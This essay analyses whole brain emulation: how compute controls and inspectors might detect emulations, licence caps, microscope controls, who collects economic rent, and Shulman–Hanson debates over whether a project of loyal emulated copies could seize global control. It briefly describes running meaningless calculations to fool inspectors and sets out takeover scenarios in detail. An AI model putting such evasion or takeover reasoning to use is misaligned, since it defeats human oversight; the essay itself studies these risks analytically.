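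Solid-state drives would be even cheaper but far slower. An emulation's 5-petabyte state would fit on about 170 large drives, which together might read 1.7 terabytes per second. Running at human speed requires moving about 11 petabytes per second, so the drives would take nearly two hours to produce one second of the emulation's experience. An emulation this slow would be useless to an employer, but someone who only wanted to keep a relative running in secret might accept the speed.

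Neuromorphic chips, which process spikes directly, could also fall outside the rules, because TPP counts multiplications and additions on whole tables of numbers, and chips that mostly pass spikes around may do few of these. The chips also don't have to come from the most advanced factories. Samsung made IBM's TrueNorth with a 28-nanometre process, which needs none of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and factories in several countries, including China, can make 28-nanometre chips. The concentration that Sastry and colleagues describe applies to processes of 7 nanometres or finer.

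Custom chips would take years to design and might work only with simple neuron models. But strict limits on AI chips would give emulation companies a reason to pay for custom ones.

### What an inspector could see

An inspector might be able to tell a large emulation from an AI system using only power meters and network counters, without reading any of its data. The emulation's chips would have nearly full memories and mostly idle matrix circuits, and would exchange bursts of small messages at every step of the simulation. AI systems usually keep the matrix circuits much busier. CerebroSim, the Chinese brain simulation, used only about 1% of its processors' peak speed.

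Other scientific work also leaves the matrix circuits idle, though. Weather models and searches through large networks of data, like brain simulations, spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. An operator who expected an inspection could also run meaningless calculations on the unused matrix circuits, which would use more electricity but need not slow the emulation much.

It would be even harder to tell whether the simulation was a copy of a real person's brain. CerebroSim's wiring is mostly random, but from outside it could look much like an emulation of the engineer. The inspector would have to open the files or ask to speak to the emulation.

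Anyone who can read an emulation's memory can also copy it. Under an inspection regime, inspectors could therefore steal the emulation and would have access to its private thoughts. Protected hardware that kept thieves out would also keep inspectors out, unless the owner gave them keys.

Before a person's brain could be emulated, software would have to trace its neurons in a scan. At 10-nanometre resolution, this would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, depending on the software. The work would be difficult to recognise because it uses a chip's matrix circuits and so would look like any other AI job.

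### A cap on the number of emulations

A government that wanted to limit the emulated population could license the hardware. Suppose it licensed 200,000 H100s for emulations that needed 20,000 each. Ten could run at once. If better software reduced the number of chips each one needed, the same licences would allow more:

N = (L / k) × gᵗ

Here L is the number of licensed chips, k is the number that one emulation needs at the start, g is the yearly improvement in efficiency and t is the number of years.

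AI is the closest guide to how quickly emulation software might become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that AI algorithms became about six times more efficient each year. If emulation software improved at that rate, a hardware cap that allowed ten emulations would allow 2,160 after three years.

A fixed limit on compute would therefore go out of date quickly. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the difficulties for compute governance, but they still consider compute crucial for developing and running AI. So algorithmic progress is a better argument against fixed thresholds than against regulating chips at all.

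Emulations would probably not improve sixfold every year. An AI developer can replace a model's whole design if a new one works better, but the engineer's operator has to preserve whatever makes her the same person. Shrinking her state from 5 petabytes to 1 would be only a fivefold improvement, and it might require deleting most of her synapses.

Larger gains would depend on discovering that much of the brain's detail is unnecessary, which could happen suddenly. If researchers found a way to run the emulation on fifteen chips, the licensed hardware could hold over 13,000 copies instead of ten.

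The government could respond by withdrawing licences as efficiency improved. This need not shut down any emulation already running, since each would need fewer chips than before. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing controlled technologies periodically, and a cap on emulations would need frequent reviews. But operators would know about improvements first and would have a strong incentive not to report them.

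A cap on chips would also limit hours of experience more directly than the number of people. The operator of those 200,000 chips could keep a thousand people on disk and run ten at a time, so that each was awake for 1% of the year. A government that cared about the number of people would have to register templates and copies, because it could not determine that number by counting chips.

It would also have to know that nobody was running emulations on unlicensed chips. If operators secretly used another 200,000 H100-equivalents, less than half a percent of the world's 44 million, the population would be twice the legal limit.

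### The case against controlling compute

Critics of compute governance have good reasons to doubt that it should be extended to emulations, even where it would work. The amount of compute is a rough guide to the danger of AI because developers have generally used more of it to make models more capable. The 20,000 chips that run the emulated engineer produce the work of one person, or a few people if she runs faster than human speed, but they could instead run at least 1,250 copies of a leading AI model. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities should therefore pay more attention to a company using the chips for AI.

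The main reasons to regulate emulations would be different from those for AI. People might worry about forced labour, about someone secretly making thousands of copies, or about a few templates taking most of the jobs. Counting chips could help with the last two, but it would not detect mistreatment, because a tortured copy needs the same hardware as a contented one.

Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could invade people's privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they disagree among themselves about which of their proposals would be desirable. Concentrated power would be especially serious with emulations because, if they are people, an agency that licenses their hardware decides who may go on living. A corrupt or frightened government could abuse that power far more easily than a rule about chatbots.

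One proposal for reducing the risks of chip controls is to leave small amounts of AI compute and all non-AI compute unregulated. This would protect students, small companies and most scientists. But the first exemption would also cover an engineer with fifteen chips, and the second might cover every emulation, since simulating neurons is ordinarily considered scientific computing. Removing the exemptions would mean regulating laboratories that model epilepsy or sleep.

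Controls also give their targets a reason to find other suppliers. China's LineShine supercomputer already has enough memory to hold at least two emulations. Export controls could limit how many more such machines China builds with foreign parts, but they may lead it to spend more on domestic parts.

Governments already track AI chips for other reasons, so regulators would not have to build a new system for emulations. Recording each chip's memory as well as its arithmetic speed would take little extra effort. Licensing emulations before anyone can make one seems much harder to justify.

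### Controls on microscopes

Before the first human scan, microscopes might be a better target for controls than chips. Manufacturers make only a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds each year, so an order for 16,000 would equal decades of production and attract attention. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a company that hired most of them would also attract attention.

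In 2024, the United States put export controls on certain scanning electron microscopes designed to image computer chips. A similar rule for instruments that can map whole brains would be workable if scanning depended on the few companies that make electron microscopes.

Controls on brain scanners would be much less effective if expansion microscopy worked with ordinary optics, because laboratories could then build their own instruments. A rule strict enough to stop them would interfere with much medical research. A group willing to wait could also stay small. With 1,600 light-sheet microscopes, it could scan one brain in ten years on the most optimistic estimate. The equipment would cost $280 million to $400 million, and the 100 to 200 technicians would look like the staff of a large neuroscience institute.

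Laws about bodies might be harder to evade. Every scan requires a freshly preserved human brain, and most countries already regulate killing, assisted dying and the use of human tissue. A regulator could require a permit for each brain without tracking cameras or lenses.

None of these controls would do much about a scan file that had already spread, because anyone with 70 large disks could keep a copy. The closest American export control to one on such files covered the weights of some AI models. The Biden administration introduced it in January 2025 as part of a wider rule, which the Trump administration said that May it would not enforce. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed the category for model weights.

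Restricting microscopes after a leak would stop new people from being scanned, including those who hoped to outlive their bodies. It would also protect existing file holders from competition.

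## Who collects the income: scan subjects, scanner owners and hardware owners

A ban on new scans would raise the income of anyone who already held a scan file, because employers could no longer switch to emulations of newly scanned people. Economists call this extra income rent, meaning money an owner earns because an input is scarce, beyond what it takes to keep the input in use. A data centre that can supply an hour of computing for $30 and sells it for $100 collects $70 of rent, until somebody offers the same computing for less.

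A copy has to earn enough to pay for her hardware. Whatever is left could go to the scan subject, the scanner's owner, the file's holder or the copy herself, and none of them can charge more than it would cost to do without them. Once several good scan files are in circulation, hardware owners probably collect most of the rent. If hardware becomes plentiful as well, customers get most of it through lower prices.

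### Why wages fall to the cost of hardware

Copies of a worker such as Hanson's contract lawyer would undercut each other until their pay barely covered their hardware. In his chapter summaries for *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects nearly all wages to end up within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

This result requires enough willing copies, no agreement to keep wages up, and newcomers who can get files, loans and chips. A company that owned every usable file could keep the price of its copies' work high by refusing to start more of them.

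Talented workers mostly stop earning a premium, because emulating a brilliant lawyer takes no more hardware than emulating a mediocre one. In *The Age of Em*, as quoted by Econlib, Hanson expects pay to reflect little beyond the cost of training. Employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

"Hardware cost" here means what an operator pays to rent chips, which may be far more than it costs to build and run them. If chips were so scarce that renting enough to run one copy cost $100 an hour, a copy that earned $100 an hour would have nothing left after paying the rent.

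### A worked example

Suppose a copy of template A produces $110 of work an hour and a copy of template B produces $100. The hardware to run either copy costs $30 an hour to supply, including a normal return for the hardware's owner. One company holds A's file, while anyone may use B's. Copies of both templates accept whatever pay keeps them running.

If the amount of hardware is fixed, competing operators who use B bid the rental price of chips up to $100, where they break even. Hardware owners gain $70. A's holder also pays $100 for chips, sells the work for $110 and gains $10.

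If A's file then leaks, every operator can use it, and they bid up to $110 for hardware. Hardware owners gain the extra $10, and the company that had exclusive use of A gains nothing.

If factories can keep supplying hardware at $30, operators run more copies until the price of an hour of B's work falls to $30. A still gets 10% more done, so an hour of her work sells for $33 and her holder gains $3. Customers benefit from the lower prices.

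| Situation | Hourly rental price of hardware | Rent to hardware owners | Rent to A's holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fixed, B open to everyone | $100 | $70 | $10 |
| Hardware fixed, A's file leaked | $110 | $80 | $0 |
| Hardware expands until B earns $30 | $30 | $0 | $3 |
| A is the only file, hardware plentiful | $30 | $0 | Up to $80 |

In the last case, A's holder has to limit the number of copies, since running too many would lower the price of their work. As a file is copied more, rent shifts from the template to whatever remains scarce.

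A 10% advantage may be too high an estimate. Overcoming Bias puts the best person's lead over the second best at just over 3%. That lead would be worth about $3 an hour with fixed hardware and 90 cents an hour with plentiful hardware. But the same post considers gaps of 10%, roughly the average difference in wealth between people ranked next to each other among the world's richest.

Cheaper hardware makes a given percentage lead worth less money. If the hardware for one copy costs $40,000 an hour, a 3% lead is worth $1,200 an hour, provided customers will pay that much for the work. A thousand copies working nonstop would repay a $4 billion scan in under five months. At $200 an hour, the lead is worth $6, and the same thousand copies would need 76 years, even ignoring interest. The owner of a single good file would then need 200 times as many copies to repay the scan equally fast.

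### Early prices

The first emulations may earn money only for hardware owners. In his essay *Billion Dollar Bots*, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), James Miller describes a group with $300 million, enough for 1,000 hours of off-peak computing at $300,000 an hour. If the emulation ran at a tenth of human speed, each hour of its thinking would cost $3 million.

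Miller expects firms and rich individuals to accept a large loss for the prestige of being first. All $300 million would go to the companies renting out the computers. The scan subject might earn nothing, since other people would presumably volunteer for the same place in history.

Miller also thinks that governments would spend trillions once everyone could see that cheap emulations were coming. That money would raise the price of whatever was scarce, perhaps years before any copy did useful work. Owners of fast microscopes could earn a lot from this spending, even if scans later became cheap. The off-peak discount he describes looks less likely now, because AI companies would probably want the same chips at night.

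A company with the first affordable emulation would then have to choose between selling copies and selling only their work. In the same debate, Carl Shulman argues that selling copies would give away the secret, and competitors would soon drive down the profits. The company could instead sell its copies' writing or software through an ordinary-looking website. Hanson correctly objects that using a copy in-house still costs the company what a customer would have paid for it, but this does not address secrecy.

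### What a scan subject could charge

Before the scan, the engineer can refuse, which gives her some bargaining power. An investor should pay her no more than the extra income expected from copying her instead of the next-best willing person. The investor will probably offer less, because nobody knows before the scan exactly how productive her copies will be.

The income also has to cover the cost of the scan. In the worked example with fixed hardware, A's lead of $10 an hour brings in $87,600 a year for each copy working nonstop. At 5% interest, a $4 billion scan costs $200 million a year to finance, so the investor needs about 2,300 copies to cover the interest. The engineer can bargain only over the income that remains after the interest is paid.

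If scanners are scarce and volunteers are not, a scan subject has little bargaining power even though her scan would be very valuable, because the scanner's owner can offer her place to someone else. Only a person whose skill is well known and hard to match could demand a large share of the income.

The scan kills the engineer, so she would have to ask for things that matter after her death. She could ask for a fee for her family, a royalty on every hour her copies work, a limit on their number, or a guarantee that at least one copy always runs. Her heirs could sue for an unpaid royalty. Promises about how the copies live would be harder to enforce, unless courts let the copies sue or she had left trustees with the power to withdraw the file.

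Her copies would have much less bargaining power if somebody else owned them. A copy could refuse to work, but the owner could start another one and try a different offer. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that investors could rerun experiments on emulations from identical starting points. An owner could rerun the same negotiation until one version agreed, to find the lowest pay she would accept. At $40,000 an hour the reruns would be expensive, but cheap compared with running her for a year.

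### Whether copies own themselves

In his published debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson lists several possible legal positions for cheap emulations. They might be illegal, or the property of whoever made them. They might be free people who rent their hardware and face eviction if they cannot pay, or free people in debt whose lender can repossess their hardware. He thinks his economic conclusions hardly depend on which of these is most common. In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan expects most emulations to be slaves in practice because the law would not regard them as human.

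Self-ownership would matter enormously to the copies, but it might change the division of income very little. If every copy of A owned herself and could freely make more copies, the copies would compete for a fixed supply of chips and bid the rental price up to $110, just as they would if the file had leaked. The $10 would go to hardware owners, and the free copies would be no richer than enslaved ones.

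Hanson argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. But low wages would not prevent slavery or make it harmless. In the worked example, A's owner can still make $3 to $10 an hour by keeping other people from using her. An owner might also force copies to work longer hours than free workers would accept.

### Families that limit their own number

Copies of the same person could keep some of the rent by agreeing not to undercut each other. Together, A's copies could charge up to $10 an hour for the right to start a new copy. Above that price, employers would switch to B. A cartel that included every good template could raise the price further, until employers preferred living workers or AI systems.

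Hanson's Overcoming Bias post about the best emulations illustrates how much a smaller agreement would gain. He calculates that if the two best families compete, the best can take 20 extra minutes of leisure in a ten-hour day and the second best can take none. If they set wages together but still compete with the third, they can take 30 and 10 minutes respectively.

Families would also charge for copies to recover the cost of training them. Suppose one copy studies for three years and her successors then work for a total of 1,000 copy-years. A fee of 0.3% of each successor's hardware bill would recover the hardware cost of the training. A leak would end that income and the family's reason to train her.

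A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post doubts that such agreements would survive. The commenter argues that a copy facing deletion will accept a wage below the family's minimum, and that one defector is enough to break the agreement because she can be copied too. Hanson replies that families would bind their members by contract, and that any family that failed to recover its costs would go bankrupt and disappear.

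Bankruptcy explains why families would want enforceable contracts, but not how they would enforce them. In his 1994 article, Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse to fund any copy whose relatives had deliberately defaulted. Data centres could likewise refuse to run copies without the family's permission. A defector would then need a host willing to break the rules, but she might find one if the family charged too much.

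Shulman thinks copying would make cartels easier to form, because a project could fill its workforce with copies of one loyal person and regularly replace them with new ones from an old backup. Hanson answers that twins fight and ideological groups split. A modest fee for new copies seems easier to sustain than the political unity Shulman describes, since every copy knows that the fee helped pay for her own training.

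Families that held out for high pay would lose ground to families that grew faster. Hanson expects people who are too reluctant to copy themselves to end up with a shrinking share of the population and its wealth. Competition law could also be an obstacle. American law protects unions of employees but can treat self-employed people who agree on prices as an illegal cartel, and a thousand copies who own themselves might look more like self-employed people than employees.

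### Precedents from cells and actors

In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour without asking her. They became HeLa, the first human cell line that kept multiplying in the laboratory. The hospital gave samples away, companies later sold the cells and products based on them, and for decades her family received nothing from those sales. In 2013 the National Institutes of Health gave two relatives seats on a group that reviews requests for the HeLa genome data, but it gave them no money. In 2021 her estate sued Thermo Fisher, which also makes electron microscopes, alleging that it had profited unjustly from the cells. They settled in 2023 on confidential terms.

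In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), John Moore sued over cells taken from his spleen and partly lost. A company had given his doctor rights to 75,000 shares and promised the doctor and the university at least $330,000. Moore said he later accepted a token settlement.

The court reasoned that the genetic material involved was no more unique to Moore than the number of vertebrae in his spine. That reasoning applies poorly to the engineer, because her brain's wiring is unique to her and is the reason anyone would want the file. Her heirs could argue that a scan is less like a spleen cell than like a person's face or voice, which many American states protect from commercial use, but no court has decided this.

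Actors have done better because they bargained before the copying became routine. In 2023, their American union, SAG-AFTRA, said studios wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and keep the scans forever, which the studios denied. After a strike of almost four months, the union won a contract that requires consent and a reasonably specific description of how the studio will use a digital replica. If a studio makes the replica while employing an actor, it generally has to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. It has to negotiate a fee for replicas made from existing material, but the contract sets no minimum.

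In 2025, after a strike of nearly eleven months, video game performers also won the right to suspend consent for new material from their replicas during future strikes. For an emulated workforce, a similar rule would stop an employer from breaking a strike by starting more copies of the strikers. A California law in force since 2025 voids some vague contract clauses about replicas if the performer was represented by neither a lawyer nor a union.

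If the engineer alone demanded a royalty based on the salary she would have earned, employers would use somebody cheaper. The actors' rule works better because it covers most major productions and audiences often want a particular actor. But a studio can still use an invented character instead of an actor's replica. Before its 2026 negotiations, the union discussed charging studios for doing this, which journalists called the "Tilly tax" after the synthetic actress Tilly Norwood. Employers could similarly avoid paying scan subjects by using AI systems that aren't copies of a particular person.

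### What scanner owners could charge

If one company had the only working scanners, it could demand a share of the income from every file as well as a scanning fee. Investors would pay the company up to the profit they expected from a new template, minus what they paid the subject. But every scan the company sold would make the next one less valuable to employers.

In 1972, the economist Ronald Coase described a problem for someone who owns all the land in a country and would like to sell a few plots at a high price, then sell more for less. Buyers who expect this will wait, so the owner may struggle to charge the high price. A scanner owner has the same problem, since files last for decades and one file can supply any number of copies.

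In the worked example, A earns up to $80 an hour per copy while she is the only template and hardware is plentiful. If the company scans B for a rival who competes on price, A's income falls to $3. A's holder would therefore pay up to $77 an hour per copy to prevent the second scan. The scanner owner might earn the most by selling a promise not to scan anyone else, though competition authorities would have good reason to forbid it.

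A second scanning company would make that promise worthless unless it joined the deal. Competition between the two would also push the price of a scan towards its cost, but perhaps slowly. If each company could scan only one person a year and dozens of investors were waiting, neither would need to cut its price to fill its schedule. Prices would fall once the companies had more capacity than customers.

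For people who want to survive, the main alternative to paying is to have their brains preserved and wait for a lower price. If ten places a year went to the highest bidders, each winner would need to offer a little more than the eleventh-highest bidder.

Even a billionaire needs enough money left after the scan to pay for hardware. Running one copy costs about $350 million a year, so a fortune of $5 billion would last 14 years if the scan were free, but less than three years after a $4 billion scan. The cost of hardware therefore limits what scanner owners can charge, and they could charge more if it fell.

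### Which hardware owners would collect

Hardware owners include chip makers, memory makers, data-centre companies, electricity suppliers and landlords. Only those with something scarce to sell would collect economic rent. A data-centre company might charge $100 for computing and still earn only an ordinary profit if its chip supplier had raised prices enough. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying the direct costs of its products, which suggests that chip designers already collect much of the rent from AI.

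Rental prices can fall quickly when supply catches up. In 2023, when H100 GPUs were hard to get, some cloud companies charged about $8 an hour for one. By 2025 many charged $2 to $3 for the same chip, because customers had more places to rent it.

Electricity is about 5% of the rental price today. The chips for one emulation rent for $40,000 an hour and draw about 25 megawatts, which costs $2,000 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Hanson expects emulations eventually to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware. If chips became cheap and power stations remained hard to build, rent would move from chip makers to owners of generators, grid connections and suitable land.

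Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, uses an economic model to ask when cheaper automated work makes scarce assets such as land more valuable. In a simple version:

R = b × (M − qX)

R is the total rent on the scarce asset, M is the economy's basic resources, q is the cost of a unit of automated work, X is the amount of that work people buy, and b measures how much they want the scarce asset compared with other uses of those resources. Rent rises only if total spending on automated work, qX, falls.

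If M is 100, b is 1 and customers spend 40 on copies' work, landlords collect 60. If the price of that work then falls by 70% and customers buy twice as much, they spend 24 and landlords collect 76. If they buy four times as much, they spend 48 and landlords collect 52. Cheaper emulations would therefore not necessarily enrich landlords, because customers might spend more on them in total.

Song also finds that owning a fixed stock of computers does not guarantee lasting rent. In one simulation, computers become so productive that customers have all the work they want, and the rent on each computer falls from 64 to almost nothing. In another, computing capacity still limits how much customers can buy, and the rent rises from 446 to 607. The amounts are invented, but the distinction applies to emulations. Hardware owners lose their rent if software shrinks each copy until there are more chips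 than useful work, but keep it if customers use all the freed capacity to run more copies.

The 1994 article suggests taxing copies to compensate people who lose from emulation, and Hanson notes that this would look like a tax on the poor that benefits the relatively rich. If the supply of hardware were fixed, though, a tax of $10 an hour on copies of B would lower the most operators could bid for chips to $90, so hardware owners would bear the tax. If the supply could expand freely, operators would run fewer copies and customers would pay higher prices.

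### When AI does the work for less

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. A worker's wage cannot stay above the cost of the computing needed to replace her:

W = p × c

The price of the compute needed to do an engineer's job limits her wage. If emulating her were the only way to replace her, the job would take 20,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the limit would be $40,000 an hour, too high to affect a living professional who earns $200 an hour. If an AI system on 8 to 16 chips could do her whole job at her pace, the limit would fall to between $16 and $32 an hour.

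Restrepo and Hanson agree about what happens to pay, but they define labour differently. Hanson counts copies as workers and expects the share of world income paid in wages to rise, though the copies spend much of their pay on hardware. Restrepo counts only humans as labour, so he treats the copies' pay as income from compute and expects labour's share to fall towards zero. Under either definition, hardware owners and their suppliers receive most of the income.

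In an older model from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson finds that machines at first raise human wages by making people's remaining tasks more valuable. Later, when machines can do most jobs, wages may fall as fast as computer prices. The last workers machines cannot replace may be paid very well for a while, but Restrepo expects their extra pay to vanish once AI can do all their tasks.

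Restrepo also shows that the total wages of living people need not fall below their level before AI. If skill and compute are the only scarce resources, some workers could always produce things without AI, as they do now. The argument is weaker if AI companies also buy up the land and energy those workers need. It does not apply to an emulated engineer, who runs on compute and so cannot work without it.

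Suppose the chips that run one copy of A could instead run AI systems that produce $500 of work an hour. If the supply of hardware is fixed, those chips rent for $500 an hour, and anyone who uses them to run A loses $390 an hour. If the supply grows until the AI systems' hourly work sells for $30, A's sells for only $6.60, which does not cover her $30 hardware bill. In both cases, no employer would run A or B for ordinary work, so their scan files earn no rent from it.

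The engineer's heirs would stop receiving royalties, and a family of her copies could not protect its income by limiting how many copies it made. Investors would stop ordering scans of promising workers. Scanner owners could still charge people who wanted to survive, and a few files might stay valuable because customers wanted a particular person's company or judgement. Hardware owners would lose the least, since AI systems need chips too. They could keep collecting rent as long as chips stayed scarce.

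## Whether holding scanners or hardware would give control of the emulated population

As long as chips stay scarce, their owners can refuse to run particular emulations as well as charge a high price. Whether this amounts to control depends on what the owners want to do: choose whom to scan, decide which copies run and how fast, or direct what the copies do.

### Three powers

Whoever owns the only working scanners can choose whom to scan. But once a buyer has a person's file, the scanners' owner has no say over how many copies of that person are run, and can only choose whom to scan next.

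Whoever owns the hardware can decide which copies run. That power lasts because the engineer needs chips for every hour she is awake. The cloud company could run her at full speed on Monday, slow her to a tenth of that on Tuesday, and keep her on disk for the rest of the year while somebody else used the chips.

Owning scanners or chips does not directly give anyone control over what the copies do. The cloud company can threaten to switch the engineer off, but it can't find out that way whether she has left a flaw in her design. To direct her, an employer needs her consent, a threat that works, or a template who was inclined to obey. Caplan thinks threats and careful selection would be enough. In an Econlib post, he sees little reason to expect humans to lose their early control over emulations.

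The choice of scan subject can therefore matter long after the scan. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends first scanning a mentally healthy person of a suitable age. It advises against scanning anyone too close to the research, because they might feel an obligation to the project. It also raises the question of whether an emulation must honour a contract that only the original person signed. A project that wanted control would have good reason to ignore the paper's advice and scan its own staff.

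### Shulman's argument

Carl Shulman argued in 2008 that a single project could gain all three powers. He was answering Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom*, in which Hanson doubted that the leader could take over the world unless a strong world government or a powerful cartel already existed. At most, Hanson thought, a leading nation might dominate as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. Shulman replied in comments and in a post of his own, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. His argument has five premises:

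1. The leading project scans people who are loyal to it and expert in emulation.
2. It keeps its method to itself for long enough to use it.
3. It obtains much of the world's computing hardware by buying it, selling services or working for a government.
4. The copies stay united behind the project's aims.
5. Their research improves emulation faster than rivals can catch up.

Once copying one of its engineers is cheaper than hiring another, the project can have as many experts as its hardware can run. Shulman writes that the limit on further progress is then "no longer the supply of expert humans, but simply computing hardware".

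In his most alarming version, the project belongs to a state with a large share of the world's computers on its territory. The state scans only people it trusts and fills its server farms with copies of them. Some copies operate military robots, some watch the human population, and the rest work on better emulations. Once their technology is far enough ahead, the copies extend the state's control to the rest of the planet.

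### Choosing loyal people

Hanson replied that a project seeking profit would choose people for their earning power and their ability to stay sane as emulations, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". Shulman doubted that profit would be the motive. A chief executive who expected emulations to overturn the economy would have little use for money earned in the old one, and might prefer to scan close friends or relatives. The project could also test copies to destruction before trusting the template.

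The cost of scanning supports Shulman's argument. If a scan costs over $1 billion and a large fleet of scanners can scan only one person a year, the leader will have very few templates, and whoever pays for them can vet each candidate for months. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that scanning a human brain will always be "a large physical undertaking", so the choice of whom to scan may stay with a small number of people even after the technology improves.

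But because the scan is fatal, the project has to find somebody who is loyal, expert in emulation, and dying or willing to die, which may leave hardly anyone. The project also can't test the emulation until the scan is finished. A thousand hours of tests would cost only $40 million at current running costs, but if the emulation failed, the project would have to pay for another scan and wait another year.

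### Keeping the method secret

Hanson thinks the size of a lead depends mainly on how easily others can learn from the leader. Early humans could not pass their improved brains to chimpanzees, so they left the chimpanzees far behind. Farmers and factory owners could copy their neighbours, so the first to farm or industrialise gained much smaller leads. He expects emulation to resemble farming and industry, with many leaks and a lead of about a year at most.

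Shulman answered that organisations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and that loyalty makes this easier. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it kept its secrets from the Nazis more successfully. A research staff made up of copies of one devoted person might leak very little.

That staff could not do everything, though. Scanning one brain a year takes 1,000 to 2,000 technicians, and the project would also depend on microscope makers, cloud companies and outside neuroscientists. Any of them could pass on what worked. A rival might need only a few hints that a person can remember, such as which proteins to stain or how much detail the neuron model can leave out.

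A larger scanning effort would be even harder to keep secret. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of his plan, the researcher known as davidad estimates that scanning one brain in ten years would take about 600,000 light-sheet microscopes costing $120 billion. That is six million microscope-years, well above other estimates. The discussion suggests that an international consortium would spread the microscopes over 10 to 100 sites. No member could easily hide the method from the others or choose the scan subject alone.

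The same discussion describes an X-ray alternative that would suit a secretive government much better. About 300 synchrotron beamlines at $10 million each could do the imaging in ten years for $3 billion. But this estimate assumes that X-ray imaging becomes ten times faster, and X-ray imaging would not detect most of the molecular labels.

If researchers published the neuron model, the premise that it is secret would no longer hold. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour open research on brain emulation, provided that operators can keep their computers secure. If computers are easy to break into, openness may make emulation more dangerous, presumably because a thief would already know how to use a stolen file or stolen computing time.

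### Getting the hardware

Shulman thought a firm could get computing time by selling its copies' work or by secretly approaching a few dozen billionaires and chief executives. It could prove to them that it had emulations by sending a long, original piece of writing as soon as they asked for one, though that would not convince anyone today.

James Miller argued that if investors expected a rival company to profit eventually, they would lend it whatever it needed, so the leader would gain no financial advantage from being first. Shulman accepted this only where lenders can rely on the courts, because a firm that succeeded completely might become too powerful for its creditors to collect from.

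Shulman did not expect a private firm to get that far. He thought governments would use national security laws to take over any project known to have cheap emulations, and doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. Hanson objected that emulation is nothing like nuclear weapons, which are useful only for war. He expected firms and countries to adopt it to save money, as they adopt other technology. He said Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and that people who plan for total war often bring one about.

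In his reply in the volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Shulman thought peace was possible, but that an arms race over a technology with one winner could end safely only if countries agreed to inspections or had reason to trust the leader. Miller feared that the American and Chinese militaries would each take large risks to avoid coming second, even if both would prefer to go slowly.

Nationalisation seems likely if each emulation needs few chips and much less likely if it needs many. Suppose the United States has 72% of the world's AI chips and its government seizes them all. If each emulation needed 20,000 chips, the government could run about 1,600, but it would have to shut down every American AI service. Seizing a tenth of the chips would let it run 160. If each emulation needed only 15 chips, all the American chips could run 2.1 million.

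A takeover by the state would also change who holds the power. A company decides which copies run only while its government respects its property, so owning data centres gives it less power than it appears to. A government can gain the same power without buying any chips, but only over hardware within its reach. At 20,000 chips per copy, the chips outside the United States could still run about 600 emulations.

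Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. High running costs would make theft harder. If an emulation needs 20,000 chips, they have to be close together, and their owner would notice losing $40,000 worth of computing an hour. If it needs only fifteen, the owner of a large data centre might not notice the theft for months.

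### Keeping the copies united

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) gave a fuller answer to Hanson's objection that even twins quarrel. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Such a group could save a copy's state when she is rested and focused. For each short task, it would start a new copy from that state and delete her when she finished. Shulman thinks this might raise output several times over for jobs that take less than about an hour. It would also keep the copies loyal, because none would live long enough to change her mind.

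He expects some people to accept deletion on these terms. They might regard it as no worse than forgetting an evening, or be as willing to die for the group as a soldier is for a country. In a survey he cites, over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Shulman notes that this example concerns a person's successors, not the other copies who carry on after one is deleted. People who accept the view in a survey might also refuse to be deleted every afternoon.

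In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that organisms and organisations enforce shared values well on a small scale but much less well on a large one. Nations, for example, are rarely as loyal as teams can be. Copies who work for months in different jobs develop different skills, and there may be no way to merge them back into one mind. A project that keeps returning to one template therefore loses much of what its copies learn. He thinks property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits of cooperation at less cost.

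Resetting the copies could slow research, because each new copy would have to catch up on the project. Suppose a copy works for 100 hours before the project deletes her, and spends the first ten reading about the project. That leaves 90% of her time for useful work. If the research has advanced so far that the reading takes 50 hours, only half her time is left for useful work. The project could save an experienced copy as the new template, but this would also save any doubts she had developed, so the project would have to test her loyalty again each time.

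Running costs affect this premise by limiting the number of copies. A project with 1% of the world's chips could run 22 copies, and the whole American stock could run 1,600. Groups of these sizes, comparable to a team and a medium-sized company, might well stay united, even on Hanson's view. But so few copies could hardly police a country. Shulman imagines a state with one watchful copy for every other resident, while all the world's chips could run about 2,200 copies.

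High costs also weaken his claim about war. He describes a superorganism that launches a surprise nuclear attack and loses 90% of its members when the enemy retaliates. He argues that it would regard this as no worse than an ordinary day of deletions, because it could quickly replace them on new hardware. But if chips were as scarce as they are now, it would have lost 90% of the hardware that limits its population and might need years to rebuild. Even though its templates would survive in storage, it would have good reason to avoid the war.

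The same unity could help keep the peace. Shulman proposes that two rival states could inspect each other with joint teams of copies, some from each side. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and the two governments would regularly reset the inspectors to a saved version so that they could not take military secrets home. A pair of inspectors would cost about $700 million a year to run, which two large governments could afford.

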